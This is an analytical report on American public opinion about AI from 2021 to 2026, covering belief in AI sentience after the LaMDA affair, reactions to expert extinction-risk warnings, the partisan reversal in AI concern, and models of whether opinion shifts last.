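The Sentience Institute, a US non-profit that wants people to extend moral concern to more kinds of beings, questioned 1,232 US adults in November and December 2021 for the first wave of its Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey. *Data Publication for the 2021 Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey* (Pauketat, 2022) reported that 18.06 per cent thought sentient AI already existed. Asked whether it could ever exist, 35 per cent said yes, 24 per cent said no and 42 per cent were unsure.

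In March 2022, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus guessed that about 25 per cent of Americans would support a global ban on developing sentient AI and about 15 per cent would favour legal rights for sentient AI. The survey's 2021 wave had found 58 per cent support for the ban and 37 per cent for legal rights. Without that baseline, anyone who saw such figures after the LaMDA affair might have attributed them to Lemoine's claims.

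The survey's second wave, between April and June 2023, had a new sample of 1,169 adults. *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2024) reports that 18.8 per cent of them thought some AI was sentient, not a significant change from the first wave. The rise of 0.7 percentage points has a margin of error of about 3.1 points, so the true change could have been anything from a fall of about 2 points to a rise of nearly 4. If a quarter of adults had heard of Lemoine, belief among them would have had to rise by about 12 points for the survey to detect it.

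Other answers did change. The average rating of how much AI has feelings rose from 33.7 to 36.5 out of 100, and the share who thought AI might harm "me personally" rose from 50.7 to 58.7 per cent. The average rating can rise even when the share who say that sentient AI exists does not, because many people could raise their ratings slightly and still not call AI sentient.

The paper's abstract and the Sentience Institute's press release, *Americans More Alarmed about AI since ChatGPT*, both emphasise the increases. The release, which mentions Lemoine among the events of 2022, reports that 20 per cent of respondents thought some AI was already sentient and 10 per cent thought ChatGPT was. The 20 per cent figure probably comes from a supplementary survey of 1,099 people that summer. The rise from 18 per cent in 2021 is within sampling error.

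### Why the comparison cannot isolate LaMDA

The two waves were about sixteen months apart, a period that included the LaMDA affair, ChatGPT's launch, the Bing episode and the open letter of March 2023. A second public statement, which warned that AI could cause human extinction, appeared on 30 May, and the last respondents may have seen it. Lemoine's claim also received new publicity. On 2 March, Bove (2023), in *The fired Google engineer who thought its A.I. could be sentient*, reported that Lemoine had compared Microsoft's chatbot to a train wreck happening in real time.

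The survey would also have missed a short-lived effect that a survey in July 2022 might have found. If the affair had raised belief by 5 points in June 2022 and that rise had halved every month, only 0.005 points would have been left by April 2023. If the rise had halved every three months, it would have had to start above 30 points for the survey to detect what remained.

So the comparison provides little evidence about the effect of LaMDA alone, but over the whole period, LaMDA, ChatGPT and Bing together produced no detectable lasting change in the share of Americans who think sentient AI exists.

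### Possible explanations

The simplest explanation is that none of these events changed many minds on this question. Films and novels had made machines with feelings a familiar idea long before 2022, and people who already had a view may have seen no reason to revise it. The public also could not try LaMDA that June and could only read a transcript and the arguments about it.

Opposite effects may also have cancelled each other out. Fluent chatbots may have persuaded some people that AI can feel, while others may have used them, noticed their mistakes and concluded that it can't. AIMS cannot rule this out because it surveyed different people in each wave. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) gives this possibility some indirect support. It compares two samples from late 2024, in which the institute put the same questions to 1,099 adults chosen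 to be nationally representative and to 1,510 from Prolific, a website that recruits people for studies.

| Late 2024 | National sample | Prolific sample |
|---|---|---|
| Have had a conversation with a robot or AI | 29% | 64% |
| Sentient AI exists: yes | 17% | 11% |
| Sentient AI exists: no | 45% | 64% |
| Sentient AI exists: not sure | 38% | 25% |

The group with more experience of AI was less likely to think it was sentient, but experience may not be the cause. Differences in age, politics, income and contact with AI did not explain most of the gaps between the samples on related questions, and people who read and watched more about AI tended to show more moral concern for it. Prolific users may differ from the general public in ways the survey did not record.

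The third explanation is that expert denials kept people from believing the claim. Most people who heard Lemoine's claim probably heard in the same news story that Google and nearly every prominent researcher rejected it. An experiment could test this explanation by giving some people the claim alone, some the claim with the denials, and some neither. The AIMS figures cannot provide that test, because everyone in the country could see both the claim and the denials, but they do allow a rough check. If the denials were holding belief down, it should have risen once well-known people began to take the idea seriously in 2025 and 2026.

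### Later claims of AI consciousness

Some specialists were far less dismissive by early 2025. For *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 experts in AI, philosophy, forecasting and digital minds, meaning computer systems with subjective experience. The median expert put the chance that such minds are possible in principle at 90 per cent. Most gave at least a 4.5 per cent chance that conscious AI would exist in 2025, according to *Digital Minds in 2025*, a review of the year. Many of these experts study the possibility of conscious AI for a living, so their views are not directly comparable with those of the researchers who answered Lemoine.

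In 2026 the claims came from more famous people. The New York Sun's *Anthropic CEO Suggests AI Model May Be Conscious Amid Growing Public Distrust* covered remarks by the head of a leading AI company. In May the evolutionary biologist Richard Dawkins wrote in the online magazine UnHerd about three days of conversation with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude. *Functional emotions and the Pope's encyclical on AI*, a newsletter on digital minds, quotes him telling it, "You may not know you are conscious, but you bloody well are." Within days, ScienceAlert's *Is AI Conscious?* (2026) carried a response from two academics.

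Lemoine had been a little-known engineer whose employer contradicted him, whereas Dawkins was a celebrated scientist and Anthropic's chief executive was talking about his own company's product. Public denials that AI was conscious were still common. The Cipher Brief's *A warning about 'model welfare'* (2026), an opinion piece on a national security site, called AI systems "internally hollow" and complained that a growing number of people thought otherwise. In late November, Sandle's *Is artificial intelligence conscious?* (2026) reported that the philosopher Thomas Nagel had dismissed the idea of conscious chatbots, while Anthropic was introducing safeguards against abusive treatment of its models.

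The latest AIMS survey wave collected responses that same month. About 17 per cent of respondents thought some current AI was sentient, according to the Sentience Institute's *People More Worried about AI and Care Less about AI Welfare* (2026).

| Fieldwork | Respondents | Think sentient AI exists | Support a ban on developing sentient AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| November–December 2021 | 1,232 | 18% | 58% |
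| April–June 2023 | 1,169 | 19% | 62% |
| November–December 2024 | 1,099 | 17% | 66% |
| November 2026 | 1,344 | 17% | 69% |

The institute also surveyed 1,151 adults in November 2025. In the text of its 2026 announcement, it gave no separate figure for that survey but said the belief had been stable since 2021.

All these later claims came between the 2024 and 2026 survey waves, and a lasting rise in belief of more than about 3 points over that period is unlikely. Belief did not grow as experts became less united in denying that chatbots were sentient, which counts somewhat against the idea that expert denial had kept it low. This evidence is weak, because most Americans may never have heard of Dawkins's article, and a brief rise in May could have faded by November.

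Ratings of AI's feelings rose between 2021 and 2023, then fell back to their 2021 level by 2026. The rise may have reflected the novelty of talking to a chatbot. If so, the novelty had worn off by 2026, even though far more people were using AI.

### What changed instead

Americans became less willing to treat a sentient AI well if one existed. The share who agreed that sentient AI should be treated with respect fell from 75 per cent in 2021 to 64 per cent in 2026, and support for welfare standards fell from 59 to 51 per cent. Gault (2026), in *Americans Don't Think Sentient AI Should Have Rights, Increasingly Hate It*, reports that support for legal rights fell from 37 to 31 per cent, while the share who expect harm to humans rose from 69 to 82 per cent. The 69 per cent figure matches the survey's question about harm to future generations.

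The 2021 percentages on policy and treatment leave out people with no opinion. That year, 17 per cent had no opinion on a ban on sentient AI, so the 58 per cent support among those with an opinion amounts to about 48 per cent of the whole sample. The percentages on whether sentient AI exists include everyone, even those who were unsure.

Janet Pauketat, who leads the survey, thinks people are reacting against moral concern for sentient AI as if such systems already existed. Her colleague Jacy Reese Anthis points to wider complaints, including job losses, data centres and low-quality AI content. The second explanation fits the figures better. If people were reacting to sentient machines they believed had arrived, that belief should have become more common. General hostility to AI could easily make people less generous towards an imagined sentient machine.

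Other surveys are hard to compare with AIMS. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which organised the March 2023 open letter, found that many Americans readily recognised that AI cannot experience genuine emotions, but this item was part of a knowledge test that counted denial as the correct answer. AIMS leaves the question open. AIMS also asks about "robots/AIs", while the Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) asked about "AI" alone and found that 29 per cent of adults first thought of chatbots and 8 per cent of robots or science fiction. Recruitment matters too, as the 6-point gap between the national and Prolific samples in late 2024 is larger than any change in belief that AIMS has reported since 2021.

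### Legislatures

The LaMDA affair involved Congress only slightly. Kahn reported that one of Google's complaints was that Lemoine had talked to members of the House Judiciary Committee about what he considered unethical conduct at the company.

State legislators who have since addressed the legal status of AI have mostly tried to rule out the kind of recognition Lemoine wanted. Utah's House Bill 249, which became law in 2024, stops state bodies from treating AI as a legal person. Ohio's House Bill 469, introduced in 2025, would declare AI systems nonsentient by law. Neither bill depended on a change in public belief about sentience. Both matched majority opinion, since most Americans with an opinion had opposed legal rights for sentient AI before Lemoine made his claims public.

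## How experts, companies and politicians steer the reaction

Google's denial that LaMDA was sentient was an elite cue, a public signal from an expert, company or politician that people use to decide what to think. *Who Gets to Come In?* (2025), a paper on American opinion about immigration, summarises earlier findings that cues tend to have more effect when the issue is complex, when people know little about politics or take little interest in it, and when the message resembles what they already believe. Few people can check an AI expert's claims, so cues about AI should be fairly powerful.

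In spring 2023, when famous AI researchers warned that the technology might destroy humanity, neither US party had a settled position on the question. By autumn 2026, President Donald Trump was resisting calls to slow AI down, and Republican voters were less worried about AI than Democrats were.

### Zaller's model

The political scientist John Zaller gave the standard account of how cues change opinion in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992). In his model, a message changes someone's answer to a survey question only after three steps:

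1. The person receives the message, which means both coming across it and understanding it. People who follow the news closely receive more messages.
2. The person accepts it. People resist messages that clash with their values or party loyalty, but only if they know enough to notice the clash.
3. The person has it in mind when the interviewer asks. Zaller argued that people rarely carry a finished opinion on each issue. They average whatever considerations come to mind, and recent ones come to mind more easily.

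The first two steps give the chance that a message changes someone's view:

P(change) = P(receive) × P(accept, given received).

Paying attention to the news raises the first probability and tends to lower the second, because attentive people have more knowledge they can use to resist. The made-up figures below show the result for a warning about AI, first as an ordinary news story and then as a viral one.

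| Attention to news | Accept, if received | Receive ordinary story | Change | Receive viral story | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Medium | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| High | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.18 | 0.95 | 0.19 |

An ordinary story changes the opinions of moderately attentive people most, because inattentive people seldom hear it and very attentive people seldom accept it. In the simplest version of the model, attention *a* runs from 0 to 1, the chance of receiving the story is *a*, and the chance of accepting it is 1 − *a*. The chance of doing both is *a*(1 − *a*), which is largest when *a* is 0.5.

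A viral story reaches almost everyone, so the least attentive people can change their opinions most. They may also be the quickest to change back, since they will hear little more about the subject. If only half of those who accepted the warning still have it in mind a month later, a shift of 64 per cent in this group will appear in a survey as 32 per cent.

The pattern also depends on whether elites agree. If experts and both parties send the same message, attentive people change their views the most because they have little reason to resist it. If the parties send opposite messages, attentive people accept their own party's message and reject the other's, so opinion splits along party lines.

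Gabriel Lenz's *Follow the Leader?* (2012) found that voters often adopt their party's position instead of choosing a party whose position they share. Lenz used panel surveys, which interview the same people repeatedly and so can show whether the policy view or the choice of candidate came first. In the 2000 presidential campaign, George W. Bush proposed letting workers invest part of their Social Security taxes in the stock market, and Al Gore opposed the idea. Views on the proposal then became more closely tied to voting intentions. Lenz found that people who learned the candidates' positions during the campaign tended to adopt the position of the candidate they already preferred, rather than switch to the candidate who agreed with them. People can follow a leader in this way only once they know the leader's position.

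### The warnings of spring 2023

Three expert warnings reached the public within about ten weeks. In late March, an open letter called for a pause of at least six months in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. On 1 May, news broke that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, had left Google to speak freely about the technology's dangers. A one-sentence statement published on 30 May said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers and executives signed it, including Hinton and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

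These warnings should have been unusually easy to accept. Hinton had given up a job to make his, and the executives were describing dangers in their own products. Companies that tried to reassure people had little public trust. In an Ipsos poll that April, 75 per cent of Americans trusted AI companies only a little or not at all to develop the technology carefully and with the public's well-being in mind. The companies' warnings were harder to dismiss as self-serving than their reassurances, although some critics called the extinction statement a form of advertising.

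Pollsters responded quickly. AI Impacts' *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022), a list updated until January 2024, includes more than a dozen polls from that spring. Most were first measurements. On 3 April, YouGov (2023) told 20,810 adults that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed a letter citing "profound risks to society and humanity", then asked whether they supported a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. Sixty-nine per cent were in favour and 13 per cent against. YouGov had not asked the question before the letter appeared, so the result cannot show what the letter changed. The closest earlier figures come from a Public First poll dated 19 March, in which 33 per cent wanted to slow AI development, 11 per cent wanted to speed it up and 39 per cent wanted it to continue at about the same pace.

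Hinton's departure also lacks a clean baseline of public opinion. Two weeks afterwards, a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 4,415 adults found that 61 per cent thought AI could threaten civilisation (Reuters, *AI threatens humanity's future, say 61% of Americans*, 2023), but it came too late to show what people had thought in April.

Several pollsters asked people whether they agreed with the extinction statement. In early June, 59 per cent of respondents to one poll agreed, as did 55 per cent in another. In July, a poll of 1,001 voters for the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for caution about AI, found 70 per cent agreement. The polls used different samples and, in at least one case, different answer options, so the higher July figure does not show that agreement rose. None of the pollsters had asked about the statement before 30 May.

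Pollsters have asked only a few questions both before and after a warning. The research group Rethink Priorities asked one of them in April, in a poll of 2,444 adults, and again in June.

| Question | Earlier result | Later result | Warnings in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI that generates text is good for society (YouGov) | 13%, January | 19%, May | Pause letter, Hinton |
| Support a six-month pause (YouGov) | 58%, 11 April | 56%, 5 June | Hinton, extinction statement |
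| Worry a fair amount or more about AI in daily life (Rethink Priorities) | 29%, April | 32%, June | Hinton, extinction statement |

People became a little more positive about text generators between January and May, perhaps because more of them had used one. That change is larger than sampling error would usually produce, and it is the opposite of what the warnings would suggest. Support for a pause did not detectably change. The rise in worry is close to the smallest change that two samples of about 2,400 people can distinguish from chance. If Hinton and the extinction statement moved opinion by early June, they probably did so by only a few points on these measures.

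Concern had also been growing before the letter. In a January 2023 Monmouth University poll, 55 per cent of respondents were worried that AI could threaten the human race, compared with 44 per cent in an earlier poll with matching questions. *Preliminary survey results* (Dreksler, McCaffary and colleagues, 2023) reported a similar trend in the United States and Europe. In that survey, which AI Impacts lists under February 2023, 91 per cent agreed that AI needs careful management, up from 83 per cent in 2018.

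Public opinion changed much more over a longer period. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* reports that the share of Americans who felt more concerned than excited about AI's growing use in daily life rose from 38 per cent in 2022 to 52 per cent in 2023. The three warnings may have contributed, but so may the Bing episode, GPT-4 and the experience of using ChatGPT.

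The polls also show how much people's answers depend on Zaller's third step. A survey question can remind people of a warning they otherwise rarely think about. When YouGov asked directly about AI ending the human race, 46 per cent said they were concerned. But Rethink Priorities found that, in their daily lives, 72 per cent worried only a little or not at all about AI's effects. When it asked people to choose the most likely cause of human extinction, 4 per cent picked AI and 42 per cent picked nuclear war.

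### Experiments with cues and messages

On 11 April 2023, YouGov tested whether hearing about experts' views changed support for an AI pause. It split a sample of 1,000 citizens into three groups. Support was 58 per cent among those who read only the question, 61 per cent among those who first read about the technology leaders' letter, and 60 per cent among those who read arguments on both sides.

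Mentioning the letter therefore made a difference of 3 points. If the groups were equal in size, a difference would need to exceed about 7 points to be distinguishable from chance, so the true effect could have been zero or several points more than 3. Eight days earlier, the question that mentioned the letter had drawn 69 per cent support from YouGov's larger sample. The gap between those two samples was more than twice as large as the 3-point difference. Some people in the plain-question group had already heard about the letter, which would make its measured effect smaller.

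Later that month, Rethink Priorities asked a more neutral question, telling people that "some" technology leaders had signed and that others disagreed. Support was 51 per cent and opposition 25 per cent. The wording may explain part of the difference from YouGov's results, but Rethink Priorities also recruited people through a different website and adjusted its figures with a statistical model, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the wording.

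Some critics of the extinction statement feared that it would distract people from harms AI was already causing, such as discrimination and misinformation. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate harms or emphasised its benefits.

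The headlines about catastrophe made participants more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms. Participants worried more about immediate harms than about catastrophe, whichever headlines they had read. In the University of Zurich's announcement of the study, Emma Hoes concluded that discussing long-term risks does not automatically make people less alert to present problems.

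The large sample makes a big distraction effect unlikely. If the three experiments were equal in size and each had three or four equal groups, each could reliably detect a difference of 4 to 5 percentage points between groups on a yes-or-no question, and the combined data could detect smaller ones. However, the experiments measured concern, which people can feel about several things at once. A legislature has limited time, so a hearing on extinction may still displace one on discrimination even if the public worries about both.

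### The Harvard event

The surveys at the Harvard talk on existential risk on 11 March 2026 are rare evidence of how individuals respond to an expert's warning. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued for about 13 minutes that advanced AI could cause human extinction. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

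*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, by Kestin and Soares, compares survey answers that 89 of the event's roughly 180 attendees gave before and after it. The 20-point rise in the median estimate overstates the typical change, because respondents chose from seven ranges and the median moved up one range. The mean rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent, and 54 of the 89 people chose the same range both times.

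Everyone in the audience had received the message, so differences between them mainly concern Zaller's second step, acceptance.

| Previous familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

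The table omits one person who had not heard of the arguments before. Acceptance fell as familiarity rose, which is what Zaller's model predicts, but people who knew the arguments well may already have taken them into account. The expert row is weak evidence because it rests on two people who lowered their estimates.

The study had no control group, so it cannot separate the effect of the arguments from other effects of the evening. People who have just listened to a speaker may feel pressure to agree, even in an anonymous poll, and this speaker had also helped write the study. The survey asked about previous familiarity only after the talk, which may have changed how much people thought they had known. Forty people answered only the first survey. If unconvinced people were more likely to leave early, the results from those who answered both surveys would exaggerate the change.

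The audience had also chosen to attend a talk about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and started out far more worried than AI researchers, whose median answer to a similar question in 2023 was 5 per cent. The researchers were not told to assume that companies would proceed largely unimpeded, which may explain some of the difference. The Harvard result shows that interested people's views changed modestly after an hour of argument, as measured that same evening. It does not show how the general public would respond, or what the audience thought a month later.

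### How the parties changed places

None of the three warnings of 2023 was associated with a political party, and support for a pause did not differ by political identity in Rethink Priorities' poll. When the parties' supporters did differ, Republicans were often more worried. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll that May, about 70 per cent of Donald Trump's 2020 voters thought AI could threaten humanity, compared with 60 per cent of Joe Biden's, according to The Hill's *6 in 10 view AI as threat to humanity's future*.

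Pew's question about concern and excitement over AI provides the longest record of opinion by party. Pew counts independents who lean towards a party as supporters of that party. Tech Brew (2025) reported that Republicans were more likely than Democrats to be concerned, by about 15 points, in both 2021 and 2023. Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* showed that this gap had closed by June 2025. Roser's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (2026) gives figures for June 2026.

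| Pew survey | Democrats more concerned than excited | Republicans more concerned than excited |
|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 31% | about 45% |
| 2023 | 46% | 59% |
| June 2025 | 51% | 50% |
| June 2026 | 56% | 49% |

The 2021 question was worded slightly differently ("artificial intelligence computer programs"), but that cannot explain the later reversal. The 7-point gap in 2026 is also larger than sampling error would normally produce. Pew Research Center (2026) gives a margin of error of 1.8 points for the whole sample of 3,488. If each party made up about half the sample, the margin for the difference between them would be about 3.6 points.

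In the first part of the reversal, between 2023 and 2025, Republican concern fell by 9 points while Democratic concern rose by 5. Over the following year, Republican concern hardly changed and Democratic concern rose by another 5 points, so the Democratic lead that opened after June 2025 came almost entirely from rising concern among Democrats.

Other polls suggest that the gap had opened by early spring 2026. In a YouGov survey from around March, 46 per cent of Democrats and 37 per cent of Republicans were concerned that some technology would end humanity, although the question was not specifically about AI. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern rose from 42 to 61 per cent among liberals between 2023 and 2026, but barely changed among conservatives, moving from 45 to 44 per cent.

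The gap between the parties depends heavily on the question. In September 2026, 53 per cent of Democrats and 29 per cent of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). Pew offers "equally concerned and excited" as an answer, and 37 per cent chose it in June, which leaves less room for the parties to differ. The parties are closer on regulation. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* found that majorities of both parties, and 65 per cent of all adults, said the government had done too little.

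### Whether leaders moved first

If voters were following party cues, the cues should have come before the change in opinion, and on the Republican side they may have. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI safety on his first day back in office in January 2025, and three days later he ordered officials to remove barriers to American AI development. In February, Vice-President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that excessive regulation could kill the industry. Pew's June 2025 survey came after all three, but the 9-point drop is measured from 2023, so some or all of it may have happened before Trump returned to office.

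Trust in government is better evidence of a partisan response. In March 2025, 54 per cent of Republicans and 36 per cent of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP*, based on a survey in February 2026, describes the Democrats' greater distrust as a reversal of the earlier pattern. The White House had passed from Democratic to Republican control in the meantime, so people may have been judging the administration more than its ability to oversee AI.

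Democratic leaders gave weaker and later cues. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democrats, released a report on AI and job losses in October 2025 and called for a halt to new data centres that December, both before Pew's June 2026 survey. But the party as a whole had no settled message. On 4 June 2026, *AI anxiety is mostly a blue state problem* (Bove, 2026) still described Democrats as having five months to work out how to use the issue. On 30 October, four months after Pew had found the gap, *Democrats see AI hate as winning issue heading into 2028* (Mills and Curi, 2026) described the party turning public anxiety into a campaign theme.

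Voters also had trouble telling the parties apart. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reported a September New York Times/Siena poll in which slightly more voters trusted Republicans than Democrats to handle AI. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported an October AP-NORC poll in which few people thought either party had an advantage. The political scientist Matt Levendusky, quoted by ScienceBlog on the Annenberg survey, thought the public was waiting to see what politicians would do. Lenz's mechanism requires voters to know their party's position, which was unlikely for many Democrats because their party had not yet agreed on one.

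Democrats could still have reacted against Trump's position, which was much clearer. He opposed slowing AI down because he thought China would gain an advantage, and in the October poll 67 per cent of adults disapproved of his handling of AI. People can turn against a position because a leader they dislike holds it, even without guidance from their own side. But a reaction against Trump's position cannot explain why Democratic concern rose by 15 points between 2021 and 2023, because Biden was president then.

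### The case for experience

The rival explanation is that people respond to how AI affects their own lives and politicians then follow them. Brookings' *The political geography of AI exposure* examined the location and voting patterns of workers whose jobs AI could affect, and Bove reported that the most exposed counties had voted Democratic in 2024. Democrats may have had more reason to fear for their work as AI tools improved. A 2026 Reuters/Ipsos poll of 4,531 Americans, reported by da Costa in *61% of Democrats Fear AI Job Loss, Compared To 47% of Republicans*, fits this account. It found that 61 per cent of Democrats and 47 per cent of Republicans worried about AI and jobs. College graduates used AI most and were the most worried about it.

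Pew's results by age suggest the same thing. Concern among adults under 30 rose from 47 to 55 per cent between June 2025 and June 2026, while it fell from 52 to 47 per cent among those aged 50 to 64. Young adults lean Democratic, and many are looking for the entry-level jobs that people expect AI to take. If a quarter of Democrats were under 30 and their concern rose by the same 8 points, they would account for 2 points of the party's 5-point rise.

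County figures are weak evidence about individuals, however, because the worried people in an exposed county may not be the ones whose jobs are exposed. The exposed jobs were also largely in the same places in 2023, when Republicans were more concerned. Experience can explain the reversal only if, by 2026, AI had started to affect those jobs more or people had started to notice its effects.

In March 2026, YouGov (2026) found that 71 per cent of very liberal people had tried AI, compared with 61 per cent of very conservative people, but 18 per cent of the very liberal used it regularly, compared with 28 per cent of the very conservative. Liberals may worry more about AI because they use it less regularly, or they may avoid it because they already dislike it.

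Officials may also be responding to the same events as voters. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) reports that local policymakers' support for regulating AI rose significantly between surveys in 2022 and 2023. By 2023 most of the Republicans surveyed were in favour, although Democrats remained more supportive. Public awareness and concern rose over the same period, so officials were not necessarily leading or following the public.

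On the evidence so far, Democratic leaders mostly followed their voters. Republican leaders may have helped to lower concern among theirs, but the timing is not enough to show whether they did. A stronger test would apply Lenz's method to Pew's surveys. Pew draws its samples from a standing panel, so some of the same people probably answered in both 2025 and 2026. If party cues caused the change, concern should have risen more among Democrats who had learned where Trump or their own leaders stood than among Democrats who had not. If experience caused it, concern should have risen more among people whose jobs or job searches AI had affected, whether or not they followed politics.

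## Whether changes in opinion last

The Harvard audience answered its second survey on the evening of the talk, when the talk's effect was probably strongest. Polls about AI incidents have the same weakness if pollsters run them only while the story is in the news. Some of the change they find may last for years and some only weeks.

### Permanent and temporary effects

A simple model divides the shift in opinion after an incident into two parts. After *t* days, the shift is

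*D*(*t*) = *P* + *T* × 2^(−*t*/*h*),

where *P* is the permanent part, *T* is the temporary part and *h* is the half-life of the temporary part in days. Suppose an AI scandal raises the share of people who are worried about AI by 3 points permanently and by another 6 points temporarily, with a half-life of 30 days.

| Days after the incident | Shift in opinion |
|---|---|
| 0 | 9 points |
| 4 | 8.5 points |
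| 30 | 6 points |
| 90 | 3.75 points |
| 180 | 3.1 points |

A pollster who interviewed 1,000 people in the first week would find a rise of about 8.5 points, well above the 4.4 points needed to distinguish two such polls. They could announce that the scandal had turned the public against AI, but this would overstate the lasting effect almost threefold. A pollster who waited six months would find a rise of about 3 points, which is within sampling error, and could wrongly announce that the public had forgotten the scandal.

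Measuring *P*, *T* and *h* takes a baseline and at least three later polls. If the shift is *s*₀ on the first day, *s*₁ after 90 days and *s*₂ after 180 days, the permanent part is

*P* = (*s*₀*s*₂ − *s*₁²)/(*s*₀ + *s*₂ − 2*s*₁).

The formula gives the correct answer of 3 points for the figures in the table. But if sampling error raises the middle poll's result from 3.75 to 5.75 points, the formula gives −8.8 points. Errors of 2 points are common with 1,000 respondents, so polls of the usual size cannot reliably separate the two parts.

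An existing trend can also look like a permanent effect. If worry was already growing by half a point a month, it would be 3 points higher after six months even without a scandal.

### Pew's six surveys

Pew Research Center runs the longest American survey series on general feelings about AI. It asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both.

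| Survey | More concerned | Equally both | More excited |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| July–August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

Nearly all of the rise in concern came between December 2022 and early August 2023. The surveys on those two dates each had about 11,000 respondents, so sampling error cannot explain the 14-point rise. Concern has since stayed between 50 and 52 per cent.

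The increase has lasted too long to have been a passing reaction. If all 14 points had been temporary and had halved each year, fewer than 2 would have been left by June 2026, and Pew would have found about 40 per cent of people more concerned than excited. New incidents could in principle have replaced the lost concern each year, but they would have had to replace almost exactly the amount that faded.

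Growing awareness of AI does not explain the rise in concern either. According to Pew Research Center's *Growing public concern about the role of artificial intelligence in daily life* (2023), the share of people who had heard a lot about AI grew by 7 points, to 33 per cent. Concern rose by 16 points among people who had heard a lot and by 19 points among those who had heard a little. People who had heard a lot were also less concerned than those who had heard a little, so growth in their share would have slightly lowered the national figure.

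Overall concern has been stable since 2023, but by 2026 it had risen from 42 to 55 per cent among adults under 30 and fallen from 59 to 47 per cent among those aged 50 to 64. Concern among Democrats and Republicans also moved in opposite directions for part of this period. An incident that alarmed young adults but not older ones could therefore have had a lasting effect that the national figure does not show.

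### Other American polls

Gallup and Bentley University have asked Americans since 2023 whether AI does more harm than good, more good than harm, or equal amounts of both. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that 40 per cent chose more harm in 2023, 31 per cent in 2025 and 39 per cent in 2026. Bentley-Gallup (2025) found that the share with at least some trust in businesses to use AI responsibly had grown by 10 points in two years, to 31 per cent. By 2026 it had slipped to 27 per cent.

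The drop between 2023 and 2025 came from people aged 30 and over. Among adults under 30, the share who saw more harm than good rose over the same period, from 30 to 36 per cent. If under-30s made up a fifth of adults, the share among everyone else must have fallen from about 42 to 30 per cent. In 2026 the share rose in every age group, and most among under-30s, to 47 per cent.

Quinnipiac University asks whether AI will do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives. The share expecting more harm rose from 44 per cent in April 2025 to 55 per cent in March 2026, according to The Decoder's *Americans are using AI more than ever while trusting it less*. It was 53 per cent in September 2026.

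Gallup and Quinnipiac both found that opinion became markedly more negative between 2025 and 2026, while Pew found a rise of only 2 points. Differences in the questions may explain this. Pew asks about feelings, and half the public was already more concerned than excited in 2025. Some of those people may have decided only later that AI does more harm than good, which would change Gallup's result but not Pew's.

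Two other October polls cannot show whether opinion changed, because they have no earlier wave with the same question. In the AP-NORC poll reported by Ortutay and Sanders, 64 per cent of adults thought AI was developing too fast, 27 per cent thought the pace was about right and 8 per cent thought it was too slow. In an ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos poll, 57 per cent called AI bad for society and 42 per cent called it good, according to ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026). Respondents to that poll were evenly split on whether AI was good or bad for them personally.

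Much of the apparent fall and recovery in negative views of AI across the 2026 polls comes from Gallup's middle option, equal amounts of harm and good, which 52 per cent of its respondents chose. The negative share was 55 per cent in March (Quinnipiac), 39 per cent in May (Gallup), 53 per cent in September (Quinnipiac) and 57 per cent in October (Ipsos).

Opinion of AI has improved in at least one series of polls. Just Capital (2026), a non-profit that studies how companies behave, found that the share of the public who expected AI to be a net positive for society within five years rose from 58 per cent in autumn 2025 to 70 per cent in April 2026. Quinnipiac's respondents became more pessimistic over much of the same period. The results may differ because people expect trouble in their daily lives now and benefits for society later, or because the two pollsters reached different sorts of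 people. Whether polls show that Americans have turned against AI therefore depends partly on the question asked.

### ChatGPT's launch and the Swiss study

In its first survey after ChatGPT's launch, conducted on 12–18 December 2022, Pew Research Center (2023) found concern about AI at 38 per cent, only 1 point higher than a year earlier. By then, people had been discussing the chatbot on social media for two weeks. The launch therefore had little immediate effect on this measure, and the large rise came during the following months.

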